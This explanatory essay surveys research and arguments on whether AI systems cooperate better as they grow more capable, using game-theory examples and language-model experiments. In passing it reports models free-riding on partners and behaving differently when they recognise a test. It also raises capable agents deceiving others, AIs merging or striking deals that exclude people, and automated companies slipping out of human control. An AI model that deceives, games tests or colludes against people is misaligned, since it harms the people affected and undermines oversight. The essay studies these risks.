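# Whether cooperation improves automatically as AI systems become more capable

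## The question and the games used to study it

AI systems increasingly act alongside people and other AI systems whose interests only partly match their own. Software agents book, buy and negotiate for different owners, and they draw on resources that no single owner controls. In most such situations, some arrangement would leave everyone better off than if each party acted independently. Researchers use "cooperation" to mean, roughly, finding that arrangement and sticking to it. They disagree about whether AI systems get better at cooperating simply by becoming more capable, meaning better at general tasks.

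The field of cooperative AI studies this question. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems and should now also work on the ability of groups to solve problems together. They pointed out that AI's best-known victories, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Few situations are so purely competitive. If two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 possible games, and in the vast majority the players have at least some interest in common. Cooperation is difficult in games that combine common and conflicting interests, which are called mixed-motive games.

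Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, dispute what they see as an implicit assumption in mainstream AI research that scaling up capability will eventually produce cooperative outcomes, as it produced gains in reasoning and coding. They worry that developers train and test systems against a static world, whereas people, institutions and other AI systems adjust to whatever a deployed system does. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that share a job, treats the question as open and reports that agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

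There are four possible answers. The first is that cooperation improves with general capability, because a more capable agent sees more clearly what it can gain from agreement. The second is that cooperation needs its own research and training. Third, some evidence suggests that post-training determines how cooperative a model is, so two equally capable models may behave quite differently. Fourth, commercial demand may produce cooperation, because customers want agents that can deal with others.

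Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training is the training that follows, including training to be helpful and reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward) on particular tasks. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report. This makes the four answers harder to separate, because a more capable model has usually had different post-training as well.

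### What "better at cooperating" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about words. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car in heavy traffic that wants to cross several lanes. Another driver will make room only if the first car commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Suppose AI systems drive both cars. A system that cannot spot the opening or signal its intention lacks cooperative competence, the ability to find, agree on and carry out actions that leave all parties better off. A system that understands the request but chooses to keep the gap shut has the competence but lacks the willingness to cooperate. A system that signals, gets in and then stays in the lane is exploiting the other, using its skill to gain at another party's expense rather than to enlarge the joint gain. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals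 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do).

Researchers judge competence by the joint payoff, the sum of what all parties receive. They judge willingness by the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which a system takes the cooperative action. To detect exploitation, they compare the system's own payoff with its partners' payoffs. All three measures are imperfect.

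Joint payoff depends as much on the partners as on the system being tested. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the partners in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In Concordia, a text simulation where language-model agents negotiate or organise collective action, they placed each agent sometimes in a majority of its own copies and sometimes alone among unfamiliar agents. They also chose situations in which an agent does well only if it uses opportunities for mutual gain. An agent's own success and joint gain then rise together by design, which makes the score easier to interpret but means it doesn't capture agents that succeed at their partners' expense.

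A different weakness of the cooperation rate is that an agent may cooperate because it has failed to notice that defecting (taking the selfish action) would benefit it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that cooperation born of such strategic incompetence could give false reassurance. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also reviews mathematical work on finite populations in which maximising cooperation need not maximise the group's welfare, and the incentives that sustain cooperation themselves use resources.

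A player's own payoff can rise because the total payoff grew or because the player took a larger share of it, and looking at that payoff alone is not enough to tell which happened.

So a system can move up on one measure and down on another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 language models through 38 games. In coordination games, where the difficulty is settling on compatible choices, the models scored fairly close together, between 0.62 and 0.85. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination is only one part of competence, but this contrast is what one would expect if models of similar skill can differ greatly in their willingness to cooperate.

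Competence can also directly help agents exploit others. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave two examples in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* seminar (2022). Understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive and manipulate them, and an agent that can make binding promises of peace can also make binding threats.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard example of self-interest going wrong is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a test of language models in several such games, used these payoffs:

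| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, since a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0.

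Both would rather have 2. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual cooperation to the outcome where only A defects would not be one, because A gains one point but B loses two. Dafoe and colleagues similarly describe cooperation as a mutually beneficial set of actions in a situation where the players could have ended up with a worse one. This game is a social dilemma, meaning that each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

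Every model that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected when the players met only once. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot games, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites. Game theory prescribes defection when the payoffs are like these and the players won't meet again, so the models' choice doesn't show that they misunderstood the game. Affonso's much higher cooperation rates come from ten-round games, where a partner can respond to a defection in the next round, so they don't contradict the one-shot result.

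Because the prisoner's dilemma is famous, descriptions of it very likely appear in language models' training data, so a model's choice in a test may partly reflect recall. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that rewording the game without changing the payoffs can alter a model's behaviour. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. With an endowment *e*, a player's own contribution *c*, a total contribution *C* from everybody, a multiplier *m* and *N* players, one player's payoff is

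(*e* − *c*) + *m* × *C* / *N*

where *m* is greater than 1 and smaller than *N*. Because *m* is greater than 1, the group as a whole gains from every token in the pot. Because *m* is smaller than *N*, the player who put the token in gets back less than one.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play in groups of seven, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 140 tokens, grows to 224 and pays 32 to each player. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If one player free-rides, benefiting from the others' contributions without contributing, and the other six contribute everything, the pot holds 120 tokens, grows to 192 and pays about 27.4 to each of the seven. The free-rider also keeps the original 20 tokens and ends with about 47.4.

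| Full contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | – | 224 |
| 6 | 27.4 | 47.4 | 212 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 152 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 140 |

Each token a player contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that player, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, and a group in which nobody contributes is in a Nash equilibrium. If all seven contribute fully, each receives 32 tokens instead of 20, which is a Pareto improvement. The first two rows also show that the three measures do not always move together. When one player stops contributing, its own payoff rises by 15.4 tokens, while the group total falls by 12 and the share of players who cooperate falls from seven in seven to six in seven. Within any one group, a free-rider finishes exactly 20 tokens ahead of a full contributor. A test that ranked agents only against others in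 their group would therefore always put the free-rider on top, even if cooperation in the group had nearly collapsed.

The experiment added a stage to each round in which players could join an institution. Members received 20 further tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another, so the published payoffs for full cooperation and universal free-riding are 52 and 40 rather than 32 and 20. Groups of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contributed more on average than groups of the larger GPT-4o (14.9 tokens against 13.7) but earned less per round (41.4 against 48.1). This seems to be because GPT-4o-mini joined the institution in only 59 per cent of cases and so often went without the extra tokens.

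Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a sharper divergence between individual and group payoffs. They put GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, into groups of four in every possible mixture and had them play ten rounds of a public goods game. In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups with more o1 players cooperated less and earned less. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. The two models differ in their training as well as in how long they think, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning alone caused the difference.

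Competence may meanwhile have improved. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary experimental evidence that reasoning models are better than other models at distinguishing social dilemmas that look alike but have different payoffs. A model can understand a game better and still contribute less, because competence and willingness to cooperate are separate.

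### The shared resource and the bargaining game

In the shared resource game, or commons, players take from a common stock instead of contributing to one. For example, four fishers share a lake that holds 80 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to 80. If each fisher takes 10 a month, 40 remain, the lake refills, and they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, only 30 remain and the lake recovers to 60. To refill it, the four must take only 5 each the next month. Over the two months, the fisher who took 20 has caught 25 fish instead of 20, the other three have caught 15 each instead of 20, and the total catch has fallen from 80 to 70. If all four take 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and cannot recover.

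Games of this kind are called sequential social dilemmas. The appendix to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes cooperation and defection in them as whole policies carried out over time, so no single move counts as "cooperate". Researchers therefore tend to measure joint payoff, through how long the stock lasts and how much the group harvests, more than a cooperation rate. The stock need not be a natural resource. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure restaurant tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, until fully booked restaurants stand half empty and hundreds of people cannot dine.

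Bargaining is difficult for a different reason, because both sides want a deal but disagree about which one. In the Nash demand game, two players divide a sum, say 100, by simultaneously naming the share they want. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Neither player has a dominant strategy, because the best demand depends on the other's: 40 is the best response to 60, and 50 is the best response to 50. Every exact division is a Nash equilibrium, and none is a Pareto improvement on another, since any change in the split takes from one player what it gives to the other. The loss comes when the demands exceed the sum, as when both players ask for 60.

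Hard bargaining can therefore raise a player's own payoff while shrinking the joint one. Suppose a player who always asked for 50 and got it starts asking for 70, and three in four partners settle for 30. The player's average payoff rises from 50 to 52.5, while the average joint payoff falls from 100 to 75. In the related ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it, and both get nothing if it is rejected. People offer about 40 per cent on average, according to the cross-cultural studies that Affonso cites.

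How often a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor predictor of how much it demands when bargaining. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated 70 per cent of the time did not ask for less than less cooperative models when dividing a sum. Demands fell between 32 and 51 per cent of the total regardless of cooperation rate.

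## The case that general progress brings cooperation with it

When two players both defect, or four fishers empty a lake, each ends up with less than they could have had. An agent that wants money, scientific results or almost anything else will usually get more of it by avoiding such losses. People who expect cooperation to come with general progress therefore think that as a system gets better at pursuing its goals, it will notice more opportunities for joint gains and get better at removing obstacles to them. On this view, nobody would have to teach it to value cooperation for its own sake.

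Two parties often fail to make a deal that each would accept if it knew the other would keep it. A sufficiently capable AI system might learn to read another system's inner workings well enough to know whether it will keep a deal. Or it might reason that a partner who thinks as it does will make the same choice, so its own cooperation is good evidence that the partner will cooperate too. AI systems as a group might also have an advantage over people, whose abilities vary widely. A policy that would benefit almost everyone can fail because most voters don't understand the economics behind it. Developers could deploy a population of AI systems that all reason as well as the most capable people.

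The prediction is that greater capability alone will improve cooperation, without courts or contracts. It is weakest in the situations where people most need those institutions. Even a player with very little intelligence can see that both players in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by cooperating. But a player gains even more by defecting against a cooperator, and better reasoning also helps that player get away with it.

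An optimist can reply that as AI systems get better at deceiving, they also get better at detecting deception. But trust gets easier only if detection improves faster than deception, and general capability gives no particular reason to expect that. Li and Shirado's public goods games don't support the optimist either, since the groups made up of reasoning models earned the least.

George Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, reduced their disagreement to whether two superintelligent AIs can both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they can. Hotz, a programmer, is 99 per cent sure that two complex systems with limited time cannot. MIRI researchers have shown that cooperation is possible between "modal agents", simple programs that read each other's source code and look for proofs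 of what the other will do. Hotz objects that the result doesn't extend to programs in general, and that nobody in a negotiation wants to hand over their source code.

The secrecy objection seems the weaker of the two, since both sides might disclose simultaneously or let a neutral party inspect them. Hotz's other objection is that advanced AIs will remain "inscrutable weight matrices". A partner who received such a matrix would still not know what the system was going to do. The optimistic view therefore depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

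### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about the long-term future of AI, proposed that AI systems could avoid much of the trust problem by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they will miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the continuing expense of getting managers and employees to act in the company's interest rather than their own.

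Two AIs could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Suppose one AI wants steel and owns a plot of land that can yield 1 tonne of steel or 3 of copper, while the other wants copper and owns a plot that can yield 3 tonnes of steel or 1 of copper. If each mines its own plot for the metal it wants, each gets 1 tonne. If they trade, each can get 3 tonnes, but whichever delivers first has to trust the other to deliver in return. If the third AI values the two metals equally, it would mine each plot for the metal it yields more of and produce 3 tonnes of each, with no delivery to enforce.

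The new AI would have no private interests, so the original AIs would only have to check its goals once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The original AIs could build the new one at a site that both monitor and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither would risk much at any point. If this is right, Dai suggested, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a single agent.

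Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goals if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. The process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check.

Dai described the AIs' goals as utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome. Neural networks don't come with a utility function. Whatever goals a language model has are spread across billions of numerical weights, and another AI that examined those weights might learn as little about the goals as a person would learn about a rival's intentions from a brain scan. Defenders of merging reply that nobody needs to write the goals down, because if each network can score a situation, the merged system can add the scores. But a language model outputs probabilities for the next word, and it isn't clear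 how to convert those into a score for how much it wants an outcome. The two AIs would also need a common scale. If one network's scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and the other's from 0 to 1, the first would decide almost everything, so each AI would gain by exaggerating its scores.

Even with readable goals, the two AIs would have to agree on how to weight them. If either plot in the mining example instead yielded 3 tonnes of steel or 2 of copper, a merged AI that valued a tonne of each equally would produce 6 tonnes of steel and no copper. As the weight on copper rose, it would keep producing only steel until a tonne of copper counted for one and a half times as much as a tonne of steel, and above that ratio it would produce only copper. At exactly that ratio it would have no preference and would need another rule for dividing the land. The outcome is all-or-nothing because each original AI values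 every additional tonne as much as the last, but the weights decide who gets what in any version. Merging removes the need to enforce a deal, but the parties still have to agree on its terms.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared goals bring much coordination. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he responded to Carl Shulman's argument that software copies of human brains would form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for common aims. Shulman reasoned that coordination brings enormous gains, especially in war, and that a mind's values take up little space, so giving every part of a large system the same values should take almost no resources.

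Hanson replied that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two rescuers who care only about finding a lost walker may still search the same valley, because neither knows where the other has gone. The coding agents in *CooperBench* also worked badly together on a shared job.

Hanson also questioned whether anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. Similarly, loyalty is strong within a body, a team or a firm and much weaker across a species or a nation. Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. He expected this to make cooperating units a bit larger, but saw no reason for them to grow until they covered the world. He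 thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman described.

A more general reply to Hanson doesn't depend on merging. Evolution has tried only a small part of the range of possible minds, and developers can explore far more of it. Some of the minds they could build must be much better at coordinating than people are. Groups that coordinate well tend to outcompete others, so developers or market selection will eventually favour such minds. This is plausible over a long enough period, but on this account cooperation doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Developers or markets have to select for it, and a competitive market may also favour agents that take the benefits of cooperation without giving anything back.

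If AIs coordinate easily with one another, people may not share in the gains. Hanson had compared a future in which robots far surpass people to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the inhabitants respect your property. He thought people could live comfortably if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*, Dai answered that AIs that can merge do not need laws among themselves, so trying to preserve human institutions for their use would probably be futile.

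Dai's later post also points to a conflict between merging and safety. Developers may want an AI to be corrigible, that is, to let people shut it down or change it. A corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that isn't, so it might lose out to AIs that merge freely. A deal among AIs could also be a Pareto improvement for those that made it and a disaster for everyone else, much as European powers that had fought one another for centuries agreed on how to divide Africa without including the people who lived there.

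### Cheaper deals for people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects people to gain too, through AI agents that bargain on their behalf. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth. Governments then impose general rules that take little account of how much each person cares. Krier thinks capable agents could lower these costs enough for people to settle many such disputes themselves.

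One of his cases is a delivery truck whose shortest route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent takes the child's asthma into account and quotes a price for entering the street, and the neighbours' agents quote theirs. The truck's agent compares the total, a "clean air fee", with the cost of another route. Suppose the detour costs $6. On an ordinary day, the family would accept the fumes for $4 and the neighbours for $1 between them, so the truck's agent pays $5 and saves $1 by sending the truck down the street. On a day when the child is ill, the family asks for $15, the total rises to $16, and the truck takes the detour.

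| Rule | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks may always drive through | $5 (fumes) | $16 (fumes) |
| Trucks may never drive through | $6 (detour) | $6 (detour) |
| Agents bargain | $5 (fumes) | $6 (detour) |

Bargaining does as well as the better rule on each day. If people had to bargain themselves, a single phone call would take more than a dollar's worth of their time, so on an ordinary day the deal would not be worth making. An agent that does the bargaining for a fraction of a cent makes the deal worthwhile. Krier adds that the agents could waive the price for a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest way to hospital.

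AI agents will probably be able to find one another, quote prices and compare routes in an instant. It is less certain that an agent will know what its owner would accept. Krier expects it to build an increasingly detailed, though never perfect, picture of its owner. A theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang, described in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, suggests that the imperfections can matter a great deal. In a market where people look for partners, and personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person beats searching through infinitely many AI representations of them. A price for diesel fumes is much simpler to represent than a preference in partners, so Liang's result bears more on Krier's grander proposals, such as agents that deliberate about politics for their owners.

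Easier communication also has a drawback, because some transaction costs carry information, as a reader commenting on Krier's essay pointed out. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant wanted the job. Now that AI makes tailored applications almost effortless, employers find it harder to tell which applicants want the job.

Other parts of the proposal rely on institutions. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, someone has to enforce the agreement. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, and reputation systems for small sums, with courts to fall back on. He calls the state's role in enforcing contracts non-negotiable. He also leaves it to the state to forbid things that no payment could make up for, such as work towards a pathogen that could kill millions.

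Someone must also decide who holds which right at the start. In the example, the family has a right to clean air. If the truck instead had a right to use the street, the family would have to pay at least $6 to keep it away. A family that would demand $15 to accept the fumes may have only $3 to spare for preventing them, so the truck would drive through on the bad day as well. Krier accepts that wealth affects the outcome in this way, and that people ask more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

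A different problem arises when a deal needs everyone's consent, as when a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood and one homeowner holds out for a very high price. Krier proposes that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these into a single offer at a common price. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, since a higher figure doesn't raise the payment and may prevent the deal. But the owner with the highest minimum can gain. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all must agree, the common price has to be at least $30,000, so the third owner sets it. By entering $40,000, that owner gets $40,000 whenever the developer is willing to pay it. Private information causes this kind of problem in bargaining generally, and faster agents do not remove it.

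As a further safeguard, Krier proposes taxing owners on whatever value they claim for their property, so an owner who names $10 million to block a building would pay tax on $10 million. This might work, but only a body with the power to tax could run it.

Krier himself raises the hardest objection, which comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Suppose that country A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against country B. Both would save lives and money by drawing lots at the same odds instead. But if A lost the draw, it could invade anyway, so B's chance of being conquered would rise from 80 to 96 per cent. B does better to refuse the draw, even though both sides understand what it would save.

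Krier answers that public prices and records would make it politically riskier for a government to take what belongs to others, and that automated audits could expose corruption. These measures help where a court or an electorate can act on what an audit finds. They do little against a ruler or an AI system strong enough to ignore courts and voters. A more capable agent would only help a weaker party foresee the broken promise sooner, and that party might turn down deals it would once have signed.

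## The case that cooperation needs research of its own

The broken promise between a strong country and a weak one is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promises or threats credible. Dafoe and colleagues list commitment as one of four abilities that cooperation depends on, along with understanding, communication and institutions. They proposed this agenda for cooperative AI in 2020 because they thought AI researchers were putting too much effort into contests.

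To measure this, they used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort research on interacting agents by whether the agents' interests agree, conflict or are mixed. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to research on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. Sorting by keyword is crude, and even 15 per cent is a minority, so the figures show a leaning towards contests but not that researchers ignored everything else.

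Two-player contests are popular partly because they are mathematically convenient. A player can compute the strategy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. When players' interests partly agree, a strategy that is safe against every possible partner can give up the joint gain, as always defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a 2021 comment in *Nature*, Dafoe and five co-authors made the stronger claim that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). They wanted more research on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, summarised the comment as a call to work on mutually beneficial joint action instead of autonomous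 systems, which researchers typically develop in environments with nobody else in them.

### Four abilities

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the abilities with small games. In one, two researchers are choosing what to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either C or D as long as they work together. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1. If the flexible researcher doesn't know the other's preference and picks D, the flexible researcher gets 0 and the other gets 0.5. Understanding the other's preference is enough to avoid this loss.

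In the stag hunt, two players can understand the game and still fail to cooperate. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hares gets 0. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects −0.1 from going after the stag, and so hunts hares, even though both know they would do better hunting the stag together. Communication helps, because if one says they will hunt the stag and the other believes it, both do best by hunting it.

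Talk is less useful when the players want different outcomes. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce a plan to keep going, but the other can pretend not to have heard. The announcement only works if the first driver has visibly lost the ability to turn.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players already know everything relevant, so neither better understanding nor more talk helps. One player could solve the problem by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. With the payoffs given earlier, the other player would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Some US states have made a promise of this form, agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote only once enough other states agree to do the same.

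Institutions can enforce such promises, or change the payoffs so that promises aren't needed. File-sharing networks, for example, have limited service to users who don't share files.

Dafoe and colleagues also point out that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, because the other player will have no later chance to retaliate. So neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning reaches the first round only if each player knows that the other knows, through at least ten such layers, how long the game is. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating for longer. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in people, who in some experiments contributed more to a public good when they had to decide quickly.

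The case has held up better for some abilities than for others. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues thought that finding common ground between people and machines was perhaps the greatest challenge in communication. Language models have since become fluent in conversation, mostly through text prediction and general post-training, with little help from cooperation research. So a large part of communication, one of the four abilities, did arrive as a by-product. Commitment and institutions are different because they depend on things outside the model. A model may be able to explain escrow perfectly, but its promise to pay is no more credible unless someone holds the money.

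Skill at cooperating with one kind of partner may also not carry over to another. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions.

They also argue that even people who expect capable systems to cooperate eventually have a reason not to wait. Cooperation relies on shared vocabularies, norms and protocols, and early choices about these are hard to undo. If thousands of companies deploy agents that follow a poor convention, a more capable agent deployed later may have to follow it too.

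This research has a drawback, since many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. Dafoe and colleagues admit that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, so it may be hard to train cooperative skills without coercive ones. They hope that coercive gains largely cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players train equally hard, while cooperative gains add up. That is reasonable if the gains spread widely, but coercive gains would not cancel out if one company's agents became much better at reading and pressuring others.

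### How neglected was the work?

In November 2020, Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, tried to judge how neglected individual research areas were. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored each area on how much it would help prevent human extinction and how far technical progress fell short of what was needed. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

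| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (several agents learning together) | 2/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |

These scores only partly support a call for more multi-agent research in general. Critch was worried about how AI systems would interact, but he expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to have caught up completely by 2030 and didn't think it would do much for human survival. So the area could be neglected in 2020 without needing a special effort.

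Critch returned to the subject in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. A multipolar future is one with many powerful AI systems instead of a single dominant one. Critch feared that competition among automated companies could gradually remove people's control over the economy, even if no single system set out to do so.

An obvious reply is that a company escaping its owners would be an ordinary failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their owners want. If the systems running the company really served its owners, the owners wouldn't let it escape their control. On this view, cooperation matters, as do good judgement and accurate beliefs, but it deserves no special status. Well-aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so improving existing human institutions would be worth more than studying groups of artificial learners.

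Critch argues that companies deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, without waiting until it is safe for society as a whole. Each competitor then has a reason to accept slightly less control. Better alignment techniques would ease that trade-off, but the competitive pressure would remain.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish alignment, a "vertical" problem between a person and the system that acts for that person, from cooperation, a "horizontal" problem between parties with different interests. In Krier's example, the trucking company and the family could both have perfectly loyal agents and still disagree about the fumes. Alignment alone therefore doesn't settle horizontal problems. The solution doesn't necessarily have to come from AI research, though, since courts and contracts already deal with many such conflicts.

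### When the environment adapts

Trivedi and colleagues presented a more ambitious argument at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. One of them, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the 2020 paper. They call the usual practice of training and testing against a static world "solipsistic." The text a model learns from doesn't change in response to the model, the reward model that scores its answers in post-training is often frozen, and benchmarks don't adapt when systems get better at them.

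The argument starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a single agent making a series of decisions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*, and R(s, a) is the reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect from following that rule, with later rewards counting for less. Because P and R don't depend on the policy, past data are a fair guide to the future, and the agent can look for the best policy.

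Once a developer deploys the system, other people and systems notice what it does and change their behaviour. The same action in the same situation may now lead to a different outcome, so the transition function P becomes P_π, which depends on the system's policy. The system is now in a Markov game, where several players each have their own policy and rewards. It can look for a good response to what the others are doing, but no policy is best whatever they do any more.

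Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss the train-test-deploy gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the policy's performance under the conditions in the historical data, and J_deploy is its performance after others have responded. The two can differ because people change their habits, organisations rewrite their rules or other algorithms retrain.

Their stronger claim is that exploiting past patterns can be self-undermining, meaning that a policy change that raises J_train lowers J_deploy. In their restaurant example, suppose one booking system gets a table for 50 per cent of its users. In the historical data, each phantom booking it makes per user raises this share by 10 percentage points. After deployment, restaurants overbook to protect themselves and turn away some users who have a booking. The table shows the results if each phantom booking leads restaurants to turn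 away 5 per cent of users with a booking, and if it leads them to turn away 25 per cent.

| Phantom bookings per user | Users seated, historical data | Users seated, weak response (5%) | Users seated, strong response (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 63% | 35% |

Under the weak response, 63 per cent of users get a table with two phantom bookings, instead of 70, but the phantom bookings still benefit users. Under the strong response, every phantom booking leaves the system's users worse off. The first phantom booking backfires once it causes restaurants to turn away more than one in six users with a booking.

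Trivedi and colleagues prove that exploiting others leaves a system worse off if the others respond smoothly to its policy and their responses hurt it more than the exploitation directly benefits it. The argument is sound, but its conclusion is close to a restatement of these conditions. The proof doesn't show how often they hold.

Some of Trivedi and colleagues' real-world examples fit their argument better than others. Search engines fit well, because spammers adapt to each change in the ranking rules and make it less useful. Satellite navigation is a poor example. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users formed weaker mental maps, but people who can't find their own way need the navigation app more, so their adaptation may harm them without harming the app's performance.

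### Would a more capable system avoid the trap?

In the strong-response case, a company that counted how many users actually got a table would soon stop making phantom bookings. An exploiter that is hurt by its own exploitation has a reason to change its behavior, and a more capable system should notice the harm sooner.

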